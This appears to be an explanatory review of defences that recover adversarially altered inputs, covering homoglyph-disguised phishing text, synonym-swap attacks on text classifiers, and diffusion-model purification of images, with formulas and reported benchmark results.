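# Can Defences That Recover Altered Text Be Extended to Images, Audio and Video?

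## What it means to recover altered content

Software that filters email, transcribes speech or labels pictures can fail when someone deliberately alters its input, even if the alteration would not fool a person. Some defences try to undo the alteration by estimating the original input, so that the software works from what a person would read, see or hear. This approach is well established for written text, but researchers disagree about whether it extends to images, audio and video, partly because they use "recovered" to mean different things.

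Phishing emails provide a simple example of altered text. In *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected emails that people had reported to a site about Bitcoin fraud, and found that senders had replaced ordinary letters with look-alikes, as in "ßitcöin" for "Bitcoin". A person can still read the word, but a spam filter that searches for "bitcoin" compares character codes, finds no match, and lets the message through. If a defence first restores the ordinary letters, the filter can find the word.

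For a photograph, recovery would mean returning the picture the camera took after someone has made small changes to its pixel values so that a classifier mislabels it. Speech recordings can be attacked in a similar way. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that Carlini and Wagner could make a waveform very similar to an existing one that a speech recogniser would transcribe as any text the attacker chose. Recovery would mean returning a recording that the recogniser transcribes as the words spoken. In a video, the attacker may alter some or all of the frames, and the defence would have to return the clip as filmed without knowing which frames were altered.

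### Terms

A *perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to mislead a model while a person notices little or nothing. For example, shifting an image's pixels by a few brightness levels can change a classifier's label from "cat" to "dog". "ßitcöin" is a relatively visible perturbation, since a reader may well notice the odd letters but still reads the same word. An *edit* replaces part of the content and changes what people see or hear, such as a swapped face or a sentence spliced into a recorded speech. Changing the wallet address in the phishing email would also be an edit.

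The *perturbation budget*, often written epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make. A common budget for images is 8/255, which *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses to test an image defence. Image files usually store each colour value as a level from 0 to 255, so under this budget a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128.

A *purifier* is a component that cleans every input before the model reads it, whether or not anyone attacked that input. A spelling corrector placed in front of a spam filter is a purifier.

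In a *non-adaptive attack*, the attacker perturbs a picture until the model alone misclassifies it, then sends it to a system that also has a purifier. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows how both the purifier and the model work, and targets them together. For example, a spammer who owns a copy of the spelling corrector might try misspellings until the corrector changes one into a harmless word. *PurSAMERE* tests its defence against both kinds of attack, and in the adaptive test the attacker even knows the random number generator that the purifier uses.

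Small perturbations can severely damage the performance of a model with no defence. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) reports a test of a system that checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. It measures the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a speaker are equally common. This rate rose from 1.25% on genuine trials to 69.35% under attack, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

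### Why not just detect, or train a tougher model?

Detection only establishes whether someone has tampered with an input. If so, the operator can discard the input or hand it to a person. That is fine for a phishing email but not much use for a car that has just photographed a road sign. Detection is also not necessarily easier than recovery. NIST cites work showing that detecting *adversarial examples* (inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them) is as difficult as building a defence against them.

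Adversarial training changes the model rather than the input. Developers generate attacked examples during training and train the model on them with the correct labels. NIST counts this among the most promising defences, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary data. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), a paper on an image purifier, adds that the protection is typically specific to the kind of perturbation used in training. A purifier processes inputs before they reach the model and leaves the model unchanged, so people who cannot retrain the model can still use one.

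Making a model more robust also doesn't restore the altered input. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, raise this objection to an earlier text defence that maps similar spellings to a single code. The code helps a classifier cope with typos, but a moderator cannot recover the original sentence from it. In a footnote, they also give an argument against their own approach, which is that in theory a classifier should cope with odd spellings by itself, as people do, without a separate corrector.

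### The formula

Call the received input *y* and a candidate for the original *x*. Recovery chooses the *x* that maximises

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

Here log *p*(*y* | *x*) models the alteration by measuring how likely *y* is to arrive if the original was *x*. The other term, log *p*(*x*), is the *prior*, which models what unaltered content looks or sounds like.

The formula is Bayes' rule without the denominator. The defender wants the original *x* that is most probable given the received content *y*, which is the *x* with the highest *p*(*x* | *y*). This probability equals *p*(*y* | *x*) times *p*(*x*), divided by *p*(*y*). Since *p*(*y*) is the same for every candidate, leaving it out does not change their ranking. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give this derivation for spelling correction in a textbook chapter, *Spelling Correction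 and the Noisy Channel*. Researchers at Bell Laboratories and IBM were already using the method to correct misspelled words around 1990.

The sentence "send it to my ßitcöin wallet" has two candidate originals. The sender either disguised the word "Bitcoin" or meant to write "ßitcöin", in which case nothing was altered. **The probabilities below are invented**, and the logarithms are to base 10.

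| Candidate original | Chance that it arrives as "ßitcöin" | Prior chance of it in this sentence | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 0.001 (log −3) | 0.1 (log −1) | −4 |
| ßitcöin | 0.9 (log −0.05) | 0.000000001 (log −9) | −9.05 |

"Bitcoin" is about 100,000 times more probable than "ßitcöin" as the intended word, because hardly anyone means to write "ßitcöin wallet", and this prior outweighs the alteration model. The alteration model alone favours leaving the word unchanged, since a sender who means "ßitcöin" will usually just type it, while one who disguises "Bitcoin" can choose from many other spellings.

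Now suppose the sentence is "tickets for ßitcöin, live on Friday", a band of that name exists, and the prior is 0.01 for the odd spelling and 0.001 for "Bitcoin". The sums become −2.05 and −6, so the defence should leave the word as it is.

Context has the same effect in an example from Jurafsky and Martin that uses real counts. For the typo "acress", when the prior reflects only how common each word is, the formula slightly favours "across" over "actress" (2.8 against 2.7 billionths). The writer had typed "versatile acress whose", and when the prior also takes in the neighbouring words, "actress" scores much higher. The same chapter warns that simple correctors overcorrect, replacing rare but correct words, such as names, with more common ones. Purifiers for any medium run this risk because they also clean inputs that nobody altered. Lee, Park and Lee (2025), in *OCR-Assisted Masked BERT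 for Homoglyph Restoration towards Multiple Phishing Text Downstream Tasks*, add that characters that look alike can differ in meaning, so appearance alone may not settle which one the writer started from.

Keller and colleagues built essentially this calculation into a defence for whole sentences. For each attacked word, their system multiplies two sets of probabilities, one based on spelling distance and the other from BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from its surroundings. This treats each word as if the attacker had altered it independently of the others.

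Wesego and Rooshenas use the same formula for images. In its simplest version, the alteration model is a penalty on the squared distance between the candidate picture and the received one, as if the attacker had added random noise. This penalty is an approximation because a real attacker's perturbation is not random, so they also allow a learned model of the perturbation to replace it.

The same formula applies to images, audio and video, but the search for the best *x* has to change. A spelling corrector can list every dictionary word within a letter or two of "acress" and score them all. The underlying difference, according to NIST, is that text is discrete while images, audio and video are continuous. Even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If an attack can change each value by up to 8/255, each could have started at any of 17 levels, so the number of possible originals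 has about 3,780 digits. No defence can list them all, so an image purifier starts from the received picture and moves step by step towards one that is more likely under the prior.

Larger alterations cause a different problem, because they can erase the content a defence is trying to recover. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to blur, distortion and patches stuck over part of a picture. Besides the original image, it estimates the settings of the alteration, such as the blur pattern or the position of the patch, and it adds a third term for how plausible those settings are. Its equation for a patch multiplies every original pixel underneath by zero, so the received picture would look the same whatever was there. The alteration model therefore gives no basis for choosing between candidates for that region, and the choice depends on the prior and whatever surrounds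 the patch. The prior can probably fill in the covered part of a stop sign correctly, but if an edit has replaced a stranger's face, even the most likely face is only a guess.

### Three goals

"Recovering" an altered input can mean restoring the model's correct decision, the input's meaning, or the original signal.

Researchers working on images usually aim for correct decisions. Nan and colleagues define purification as turning the attacked picture into one that the classifier labels correctly. Their definition does not require the result to match the original. They treat ordinary image restoration, such as removing blur from an old photograph, as a related but separate task that involves no adversary.

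A defence that aims to recover meaning needs a measure other than classifier accuracy. *The Lies Characters Tell* (2025) uses language models to remove look-alike characters from tweets and scores the output by its similarity to the original tweets.

The strictest goal is to recover the original exactly, so a near miss counts as a failure. *Close or Cloze* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) states this goal for single words. If *p* is the attacker's alteration and *w* is a dictionary word, the recovery function *r* must satisfy *r*(*p*(*w*)) = *w* without access to *p* or the dictionary.

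In text, a defence tends to meet all three goals at once. Restoring "ßitcöin" to "Bitcoin" recovers the original string, gives a reader the meaning, and gives the filter the word it searches for. A character can't be slightly off the way a pixel can, and the best restorer that Lee, Lee and colleagues tested got about 96% of words exactly right. A defence can still meet one goal and miss another. A spell checker in the same study turned one threat into "i will delete everything love got about you", which a filter might well still catch but which is not what the blackmailer wrote. Keller and colleagues scored their system on restoring sentences partly because correct classification is an easier test, since a classifier can reach the right answer with part of its input destroyed.

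With images the gap is much wider. Purifiers based on a *diffusion model*, a generative model trained to remove noise step by step, were supposed to work by bringing an attacked picture back towards the clean one. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) tested this on small photographs attacked with a budget of 8/255. Purification moved the pictures further from the clean originals, increasing the distance from 1.077 to 3.641. The largest change to any single value grew from 0.031 to 0.316 of the full range, or from about 8 brightness levels to about 80.

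They acknowledge that pixel distances can mislead, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel gives a large distance but no visible difference. So they also used SSIM, a score of structural similarity on which 1 means identical. Compared with the original, the attacked picture scored 0.965 and the cleaned one 0.796. The attacked picture was closer to the original by both measures.

The classifier still did well on the cleaned pictures. In the same study, a model behind this type of purifier had a *clean accuracy* (the share of unattacked inputs it classifies correctly) of 86.0% and a *robust accuracy* (the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget) of 71.9%. The robust accuracy depends heavily on the attacker not knowing the purifier's random choices, and it drops to 23.7% when the attack and the test use the same ones. Even then, the model correctly classified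 some pictures that had moved further from their originals.

Whether a decision is correct also has to be judged for a particular model, because a change that helps one model can harm another. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that cleaning a recording to help a speech recogniser can remove the evidence a second system needs to detect a fake voice.

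### Four views

The literature contains four broad positions on whether recovery extends beyond text. The first is that it does, with a diffusion model as the prior for images in the way a language model is for words. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) made this case early, using a purifier that adds enough noise to mask the perturbation and then removes the noise. The second position is that restoration works only until an attacker takes the purifier into account. Other researchers would first convert the media into something closer to words, either plain text or the short sequence of discrete codes that a *neural codec* (a learned compressor) produces. The fourth position is that content replaced by an edit can be recovered only if someone stored information about it in advance, for instance in a *recovery watermark*, which is hidden data placed in a file before release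 so that altered parts can be rebuilt later.

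## How altered text is recovered, and how well

Recovery has worked best in text, but with uneven results. Some defences almost perfectly restore letters that were replaced with look-alikes in real scam emails, but they can do much worse on kinds of alteration they were not trained on. None of the methods below reliably recovers a word that an attacker has replaced with a synonym.

### Five methods on the same emails

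Lee and colleagues compared five methods on their set of phishing emails, which contains 325,580 sentences. Scammers had altered 26,591 of these, and annotators worked out the intended wording by hand. The researchers altered the other 298,989 with a program that gives each character a one-in-five chance of being replaced by a similar-looking one. The mixed set in the table combines both kinds, so about 92% of it was altered by the program. A word counts as correct only if it exactly matches the original word in the same position.

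| Method | What it uses to find the original | Words correct, real alterations | Words correct, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | A list of similar characters | 55.2% | 35.5% |
| Character recognition | The shape of each character | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| Spell-checker | A dictionary | 89.1% | 72.8% |
| Character-level BERT | Training on altered sentences and their originals | 99.8% | 95.7% |
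| GPT-4o mini | General training and a one-line instruction | 71.7% | 52.0% |

About 42% of the words in each set needed no repair, so a defence that changed nothing would score roughly 42%. On the mixed set, the look-up table and character recognition both score below that, which suggests they spoil words that needed no repair.

### Look-up tables and rules

A look-up table replaces each listed character with the ordinary letter it resembles. It needs no training, but it misses any character not on the list, including many that the scammers used. It also replaces a given symbol with the same letter every time, although one symbol in the emails stood for "a", "o", "u", "d", "g" or "q" depending on the word.

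Rules can handle more than single characters. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) applies a set of rules to Polish text before a classifier checks it for harmful content. The rules turn Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes into Latin letters, close up words that are s p a c e d out, shorten runs of repeated letters, and change digits back into letters, so "h4te" becomes "hate". They leave web addresses, email addresses and genuine numbers alone.

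The researchers attacked 520 harmful prompts in six ways and scored the classifier by macro F1, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, averaged over five categories of harm. The score was 0.496 on the original prompts. The attacks lowered it to 0.405 on average, and the rules raised it to 0.473. The rules also cut the share of the classifier's decisions that changed under attack from 8.7% to 3.0%. After cleaning, look-alike letters changed no decisions, but a heavy combination of alterations still changed 7.8%.

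Górski and colleagues call this test "a partly closed loop" because the rules reverse transformations that the researchers had applied themselves. They had also used three of the six transformations to train the classifier. They conclude that the rules work against the kinds of disguise the researchers can generate, but this doesn't establish how well the rules would work against someone trying to evade them.

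One of the six attacks strips the accents from Polish letters, and the rules are designed not to reverse it. Without its accent, "sąd" (court) becomes "sad" (orchard), and a rule that works on single letters can't distinguish the altered word from an intended "sad".

### Character recognition and spell-checking

Character recognition draws each character as a small picture and picks the ordinary letter it most resembles, so it can handle characters that nobody has listed. In the phishing emails, it did worst on accented letters, turning "have started" into "hqva stqrtad". It couldn't detect that these aren't words because it treats each character separately and has no dictionary to check against.

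A spell-checker does have one, and by picking the closest real word it gets 89.1% of words right in the real emails. The method depends on most of the letters being unaltered, and often they aren't. The scammers' sentences fall into three groups, with about 8%, 33% and 67% of their characters altered. The lightly altered sentences mostly have accents added to vowels, the middle group uses Greek letters, and the most heavily altered group uses many scripts, including Armenian. The spell-checker's accuracy drops sharply as the share of altered characters rises. In one sentence it found no candidate for either word of "internet activities".

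### Character-level language models

BERT normally takes in text as words or chunks of words, and a single odd letter can break a chunk into meaningless pieces. The character-level version takes in one character at a time. Lee and colleagues trained it on altered sentences paired with their originals, so it learned to use context to identify which letter a symbol stands for and can restore the same symbol as "a" in one word and "q" in another.

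The model makes most of its errors where two or more altered characters are adjacent, because it uses neighbouring characters to identify an altered one. It restored "beast" as "eeast", "seller" as "sellet" and "mail" as "mall". A dictionary check afterwards would catch the first two but not "mall", which is a real word.

The 99.8% on real emails probably overstates how well the model would do on a new scam. When the researchers trained it on only 1% of the sentences, it still got 97.0% of words right on the real alterations, but only 56.3% on the mixed set. This is probably because scammers reuse their messages, so a random split would put near-copies of the same email in both the training and the test data. The artificial alterations vary much more.

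Moffett and Dhingra directly tested how well text is recovered when the kind of alteration is unfamiliar. They altered 7,911 English words using nine strategies. Some respell a word by its sound, some imitate typing errors, and some substitute look-alike characters. Five people, given the altered words one at a time without a surrounding sentence, recovered 64.1% of them. People also make spelling mistakes when they type their answers, so this figure is not an upper limit.

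The researchers then trained ByT5, a small language model that works on the raw bytes of a text. After training on look-alike attacks, it scored about 79% on them, 15.7 percentage points above people, who scored about 63%. When trained only on sound-based respellings and typing errors, it scored about 22% on the look-alikes, 40.9 points below people. So little of what the model learned from some kinds of alteration carried over to a kind it had not been trained on.

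Surrounding text gives language models only limited help in recovering altered words, and it sometimes causes errors. Moffett and Dhingra placed single altered words in the abstracts of scientific papers and asked three open language models to restore them. With the abstract, the models recovered between 35% and 53% of the words they had missed in isolation, but got wrong between 7% and 18% of the words they had recovered in isolation.

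Good recovery improves the decision that follows. In another experiment, the researchers used look-alike characters to alter half the words in social media comments, and a language model then rated how hateful, offensive or toxic the comments were. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful comment gets a higher rating than a harmless one. The attack lowered AUC from 0.80 to 0.65. Running the comments through ByT5 first raised it to 0.77, recovering 80% of the loss. In this experiment, ByT5 had trained on the same kinds of attack that it faced.

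### Large language models

A large language model can restore altered text on request, without special training. In Moffett and Dhingra's test, GPT-4 beat people by 8.7 points overall after 50 worked examples. GPT-4o mini did poorly on the phishing emails, but partly for reasons unrelated to reading. It refused to help with about 13% of the mixed set because the content was threatening. It also tended to rephrase, which lowered its score because one added word shifts every later word out of position. On a measure that ignores word order, it did slightly better than the spell-checker on the real emails (89.7% against 87.3%). But when altered characters dominated a sentence, it invented text, returning "I will delete everything I've got about you" as "i will let you know about what you".

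In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese text. Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are themselves characters, so a writer can disguise 加 ("add") by writing its two halves, 力 and 口, side by side, or by using Japanese symbols that look like them. Two people identified 99.1% of the altered characters without any context. The models instead classified whole messages as hostile, abusive, harmless or unclear. Of the messages they classified correctly in unaltered form, they classified only 75.7% correctly after alteration.

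The two figures measure different things. The people named single characters, and the researchers had already thrown out any disguise they couldn't read themselves. Much of the damage to the models also seems to come from odd-looking text in general, rather than from failures to read the important words. When the researchers disguised only the words that determined the label, the models lost 22.7% of their correct decisions. When they disguised only the other words, the models still lost 18.4%.

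Wang and colleagues also asked each model to write down the characters it was given, then the intended message, and finally its judgement. Depending on how strictly the researchers scored the answers, the first mistake was in reading the characters in 17% to 34% of responses, in recovering the message in 10% to 15%, and in the judgement in 27% to 39%. Many of the judgement errors probably have nothing to do with the disguise, since the models labelled only about 65% of the unaltered messages correctly in a closely controlled part of the benchmark. Warning the models that the text might be disguised raised the share of correct decisions they kept by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

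In the same controlled part, giving the models a picture of the text raised the share of decisions kept from 76.2% to 80.7% for characters built from foreign symbols, but lowered it from 83.6% to 78.1% for characters split into their parts. The comparison is approximate because the picture results leave out two models that accept only text.

The gap between people and models is wider in Korean. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, combined several disguises in each sentence, such as respelling by sound, foreign scripts and scrambled syllables. They scored the restored sentences from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters matched the originals. Native speakers scored 82, GPT-4.1 scored 53 after five examples, and a smaller model the researchers trained for the task scored 36. On 144 disguised reviews from sites such as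 Agoda and Google Maps, the trained model scored 22. Newer models would probably narrow the gap, but this result gives reason to doubt that a method proven on English scam emails will work in every language.

Even a model that recovers most altered text can have gaps that an attacker can look for. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) notes that popular language models recognise many look-alike characters and replace them without help. Its method is to ask the models about candidate characters one at a time and keep those that people read easily but the models fail to recognise. One was a variant of the digit "7" that Gemini did not identify. Digits are hard to recover because the rest of a sentence rarely indicates which number belongs there.

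Language models may also recover words internally without writing them out. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models questions split into single characters instead of the usual chunks. At each layer, they compared the model's internal activity with its stored representations of whole words. At the best layer, between 51% and 97% of the original words were among the five closest matches for at least one position in the text. When the researchers subtracted the part of the activity that corresponded to each word, from the early layers onwards, the models' answers became much worse, so the models were using the recovered words.

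This is evidence of a recovery mechanism, but not of resistance to disguised text, because every letter in the input was correct. The share of words a model recovers is also a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses. On one set of science questions, Llama 3.2 recovered about 70% of the words and lost 36 points of accuracy, while Qwen2.5 recovered 54% and lost 2 points. Within a family of models, recovery in the early layers was associated with smaller losses. Since the recovered words stay inside the model, a keyword filter or a human moderator can't use them.

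### Synonyms and changed facts

Besides disguising how words are written, an attacker can replace them with other correctly spelt words. TextFooler, a widely used attack program, swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier gives the wrong answer. In one film review it changed "I have" to "I possess" and "to know" to "to realize".

A misspelling such as "ßitcöin" is easy to locate because it is not in any dictionary, and few real words resemble it. A dictionary check can't detect a substituted word such as "possess". The prior that strongly favoured "Bitcoin" in the earlier example can barely separate "know" from "realize", because both are normal English. There are also far more possible originals. If an attacker has swapped three words in a 40-word news item, and each could have replaced any of 50 others, a defender who doesn't know which three were swapped has over a billion possible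 originals to consider.

In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Song and Qiu (2022) hide words at random, or insert blanks between them, and have BERT fill the gaps. They repeat this ten times and average the classifier's answers. The defence doesn't need to find the swapped words, because they expect those words will often be among the ones hidden. On film reviews, the TextFooler attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 94.1% to 20.4% when it could choose from 12 substitutes per word. With the defence, accuracy was 81.5%. When the attack had 50 substitutes per word, accuracy was 2.8% without the defence and 51.0% with it.

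Some of that improvement comes from adversarial training, which the full system includes. In a smaller test without it, masking and refilling ten copies of each text raised accuracy under attack from 10% to 72%, but using a single copy raised it to only 20%. The attack program could query the defended classifier for its scores but had no information about how the defence worked.

The classifier often returns to the correct answer even though the text is still wrong. A reviewer wrote that oil "can not last forever". The attack changed this to "oils can not last endless", and one of the cleaned versions reads "oils production can not last for endless years". The classifier correctly rated this version as a positive review, although the original sentence was not restored.

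Larger models write better sentences but don't solve this problem. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite attacked news items. On one news dataset, an attack with 50 substitutes per word reduced a classifier's accuracy to 19.4%, and the rewriting raised it to 81.3%. However, the prompt gave GPT-3.5 the correct category and asked for a sentence that the classifier would put there. A real filter doesn't have the correct category, since that is what it is meant to find. Without the instruction to correct the label, accuracy was 78%, which Moraffah and colleagues take to mean that the method also works when the label is unknown. A plain request to paraphrase reached only 52.7%.

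Rewriting can restore a text's correct classification even when it leaves some altered words in place. In one of their examples, the attack changed a police force's "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a story about phishing. GPT-3.5 kept the altered phrase in an otherwise fluent sentence, but the classifier still put the story back in the right category.

Other defences do not try to restore the original wording. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, paraphrase the input, summarise it, or translate it into another language and back, and can combine the resulting classifications by vote. This is meant to keep the meaning while discarding rare words or unusual phrasing that might carry an attack. Dang and Ma (2026), in *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, leave the words unchanged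 and correct the sentence's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the classifier, by moving it back towards the region where unaltered sentences lie. They report better accuracy under attack and no loss on clean text.

Changed facts are even harder to recover. One of the phishing emails contains a demand for 0.019 bitcoin. If someone changed that to 0.091, the sentence would be just as grammatical and plausible, so even a perfect model of English would not assign a higher probability to the true amount. A paraphrase would repeat the false one. A wrong guess at a replaced synonym keeps most of the meaning, but a wrong guess at the amount changes how much the email demands.

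### What the successes depended on

The successful methods worked with a finite vocabulary. Lee and colleagues counted 34 disguises for the letter "i" alone, but all of them stand for one letter of a small alphabet. Most strings of letters are also not words, so a defence can reject nearly every candidate. That advantage disappears for a bitcoin wallet address, where one string of characters is as likely as another. Lee and colleagues removed those addresses before their test, so the 99.8% figure does not cover them.

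Attackers also had to keep their text legible. A scammer needs the victim to read the message and pay, so enough of each word has to survive for a person to work it out. Wang and colleagues describe a disguise that breaks the four characters of 小肚鸡肠 ("narrow-minded") into so many fragments that Chinese readers struggle to identify the phrase. Some attacks in research papers may also be too hard to read. People failed to recover more than a third of Moffett and Dhingra's altered words, although a sentence around them would have helped.

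Finally, researchers could score a defence by checking each answer exactly, without relying on anyone's opinion, and could make as many training examples as they liked by altering clean text. With synonym swaps, the tests mostly checked whether the classifier gave the right label, so "hoax battalion leiter" counts as a success.

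## The case that restoration carries over to images

Recovering altered text depended mostly on the prior, the defence's knowledge of which text is likely, although a finite vocabulary also makes the search for the original easier. On the phishing emails, the method that had learned to use context did best. If recovery works because of the prior, extending it to images only requires replacing the model of language with a model of natural images.

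Images are predictable enough to restore. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, edges continue, and a random arrangement of pixel values almost always looks like static. The attacker is also more constrained than a scammer, who can alter most of the characters in a sentence. A budget of 8/255 allows only a slight change to each colour value, so the defence only has to remove a faint pattern that photographs don't normally contain.

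A diffusion model can supply this prior, although it outputs a denoised picture and not a probability. Wesego and Rooshenas use a result called Tweedie's formula to connect the two:

$$D(z, \sigma) = z + \sigma^2 \, \nabla \log p_\sigma(z)$$

Here *z* is a picture containing noise of size σ, and *D*(*z*, σ) is the model's denoised version of it. The last term contains the direction in which the log-probability of *z* rises fastest, under the prior smoothed by the noise. Subtracting the noisy picture from the denoised one therefore gives this direction, which an image purifier needs for its step-by-step search.

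### Adding noise and then removing it

DiffPure, the method that *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* introduced, begins by adding noise to the received picture:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; \epsilon$$

In this equation, *x*ₐ is the attacked picture and ε is random noise, drawn separately for every colour value, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The defender chooses *t*\*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how long the noising runs. α starts at 1 and shrinks as *t*\* grows, so the picture fades while the noise increases.

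This example uses a single value on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker raised it from 0.40 to 0.46, a change of just under 8 brightness levels. In this example, the random draw is 0.5, and the two settings of α below are only illustrations.

| | Low noise (α = 0.999) | High noise (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked value after noising | 0.476 | 0.679 |
| Unattacked value after the same noising | 0.416 | 0.636 |
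| Difference due to the attacker | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Typical size of the noise | 0.032 | 0.707 |

At low noise, the attacker's change is about twice the size of the noise and would probably survive. At high noise, the change is about a seventeenth the size of the noise, so almost no trace of it remains in the noisy value.

The same noise also hides any detail one pixel wide, such as a cat's whisker. Larger features survive because they cover many pixels. If a dark patch and a light patch differ by 0.30, the difference shrinks to 0.21 at α = 0.5. Averaging over 100 pixels cuts the noise to about 0.07, so the patches are still distinguishable. A typical perturbation pushes some pixels up and their neighbours down, so averaging doesn't preserve it as well.

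DiffPure then runs a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise. At each step, the model estimates how to change the picture to make it more probable. DiffPure moves the picture slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. The result goes to an ordinary classifier.

The paper's first theorem is that attacked and clean pictures, as two populations, become steadily harder to tell apart as the noise increases. Its second theorem limits how far the cleaned picture can be from the original. That limit is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it is smallest when the defence adds no noise and returns the attacked picture unchanged. The theorems therefore guarantee that the perturbation fades, but not that the cleaned picture is closer to the original than the attacked one was. This is consistent with Yuezhang and Wei's finding that purification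 moved pictures further from their originals.

### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the details that identify the object. The DiffPure paper measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 pictures in ten categories, with a budget of 8/255. Raising *t*\* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. Over a wider range, clean accuracy kept falling as noise increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

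The right amount of noise also depends on the classification task. For portraits, where the task was only to detect glasses, clean accuracy was still 93.8% at a *t*\* of 0.5. Glasses cover enough of a face to survive noise that would destroy smaller details.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, illustrate the loss with a photograph of a panda. With the type of diffusion model that DiffPure uses, fine details such as a bamboo stick begin to disappear at a noise level of 4, and by level 16 the panda is unrecognisable. The denoiser fills such gaps with plausible but invented detail and may produce a picture from a different category, which Nguyen and colleagues call a purification error. They point out that DiffPure's theorem about the two populations doesn't rule this out, since a cleaned picture can look natural and still show the wrong thing.

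Their own method adds much more noise, then uses the received picture to guide the denoising. Each denoising step pulls the image towards a random point a short distance from the received picture. The pull has to stop before the end, because otherwise the model restores the perturbation along with the detail. When the researchers left it on until the last step, robust accuracy was close to zero. Stopping it earlier let them raise the noise to level 16, which improved robust accuracy and left clean accuracy mostly unchanged.

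Their method is also faster, taking 1.1 seconds per picture where DiffPure takes 4.1 seconds on the same hardware. Both times are for pictures from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Even 1.1 seconds is probably too slow for a car that has to recognise road signs.

### Evidence that the prior does the work

The best evidence for the prior comes from attacks that a defence wasn't trained on. In the DiffPure paper's comparison, a classifier adversarially trained on changes of up to 8/255 per value got 49.0% of pictures right under that kind of attack, but only 4.8% under an attack that slightly warps the picture. An ordinary classifier with DiffPure in front of it got 70.0% and 55.0%. DiffPure's diffusion model trains only on unaltered pictures, so its prior doesn't depend on any particular attack. The adversarially trained classifier's weakness resembles that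 of ByT5 in text, which did badly on look-alike letters when it had trained only on other kinds of alteration.

Better generative models also seem to give better recovery. On the glasses test, with a budget of 16/255, robust accuracy was 0% with a variational autoencoder (an older kind of generative model), 75.0% with the best generative adversarial network, and 90.6% with a diffusion model. However, the older models compress the picture into a code and rebuild it, while DiffPure adds noise and removes it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

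Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the prior accounts for only part of the protection. The researchers kept the diffusion model but removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Since the prior hadn't changed, much of the measured protection came from randomness, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict what the purifier will do. Stronger attacks have since lowered the 70.6% to about 47%, according to results that Nguyen and colleagues compiled.

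### Recovery as a search

DiffPure adds noise to the received picture once, up to a set level, and then removes it. Other purifiers repeatedly adjust the picture to make it more probable under the prior. TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas, does this using two denoised estimates at each step.

It makes one copy of the current picture with a little noise and another with a lot, and the diffusion model denoises both. The lightly noised copy gives a fine estimate, *u*_f, which keeps the picture's details but may also keep part of the perturbation. The heavily noised copy gives a coarse estimate, *u*_c, which has lost more of the perturbation but also some of the detail. TARO combines them into a target,

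$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

moves the picture towards that target, and repeats the process from the new picture.

The number γ sets the weight of the fine estimate. Suppose the coarse estimate for one pixel is 0.30 and the fine estimate is 0.42. With γ at 0.5, the target is halfway between them, at 0.36. With γ at 1, the target equals the fine estimate. With γ at 1.5, the target is 0.48, which goes beyond the fine estimate and exaggerates whatever the coarse estimate lost.

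Wesego and Rooshenas tested six values of γ on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255. Without a purifier, the classifier correctly labelled 94.8% of clean pictures and none of the attacked ones.

| γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.3% | 73.6% |
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| 1 | 91.5% | 85.9% |
| 1.5 | 93.1% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| 3 | 91.5% | 55.8% |

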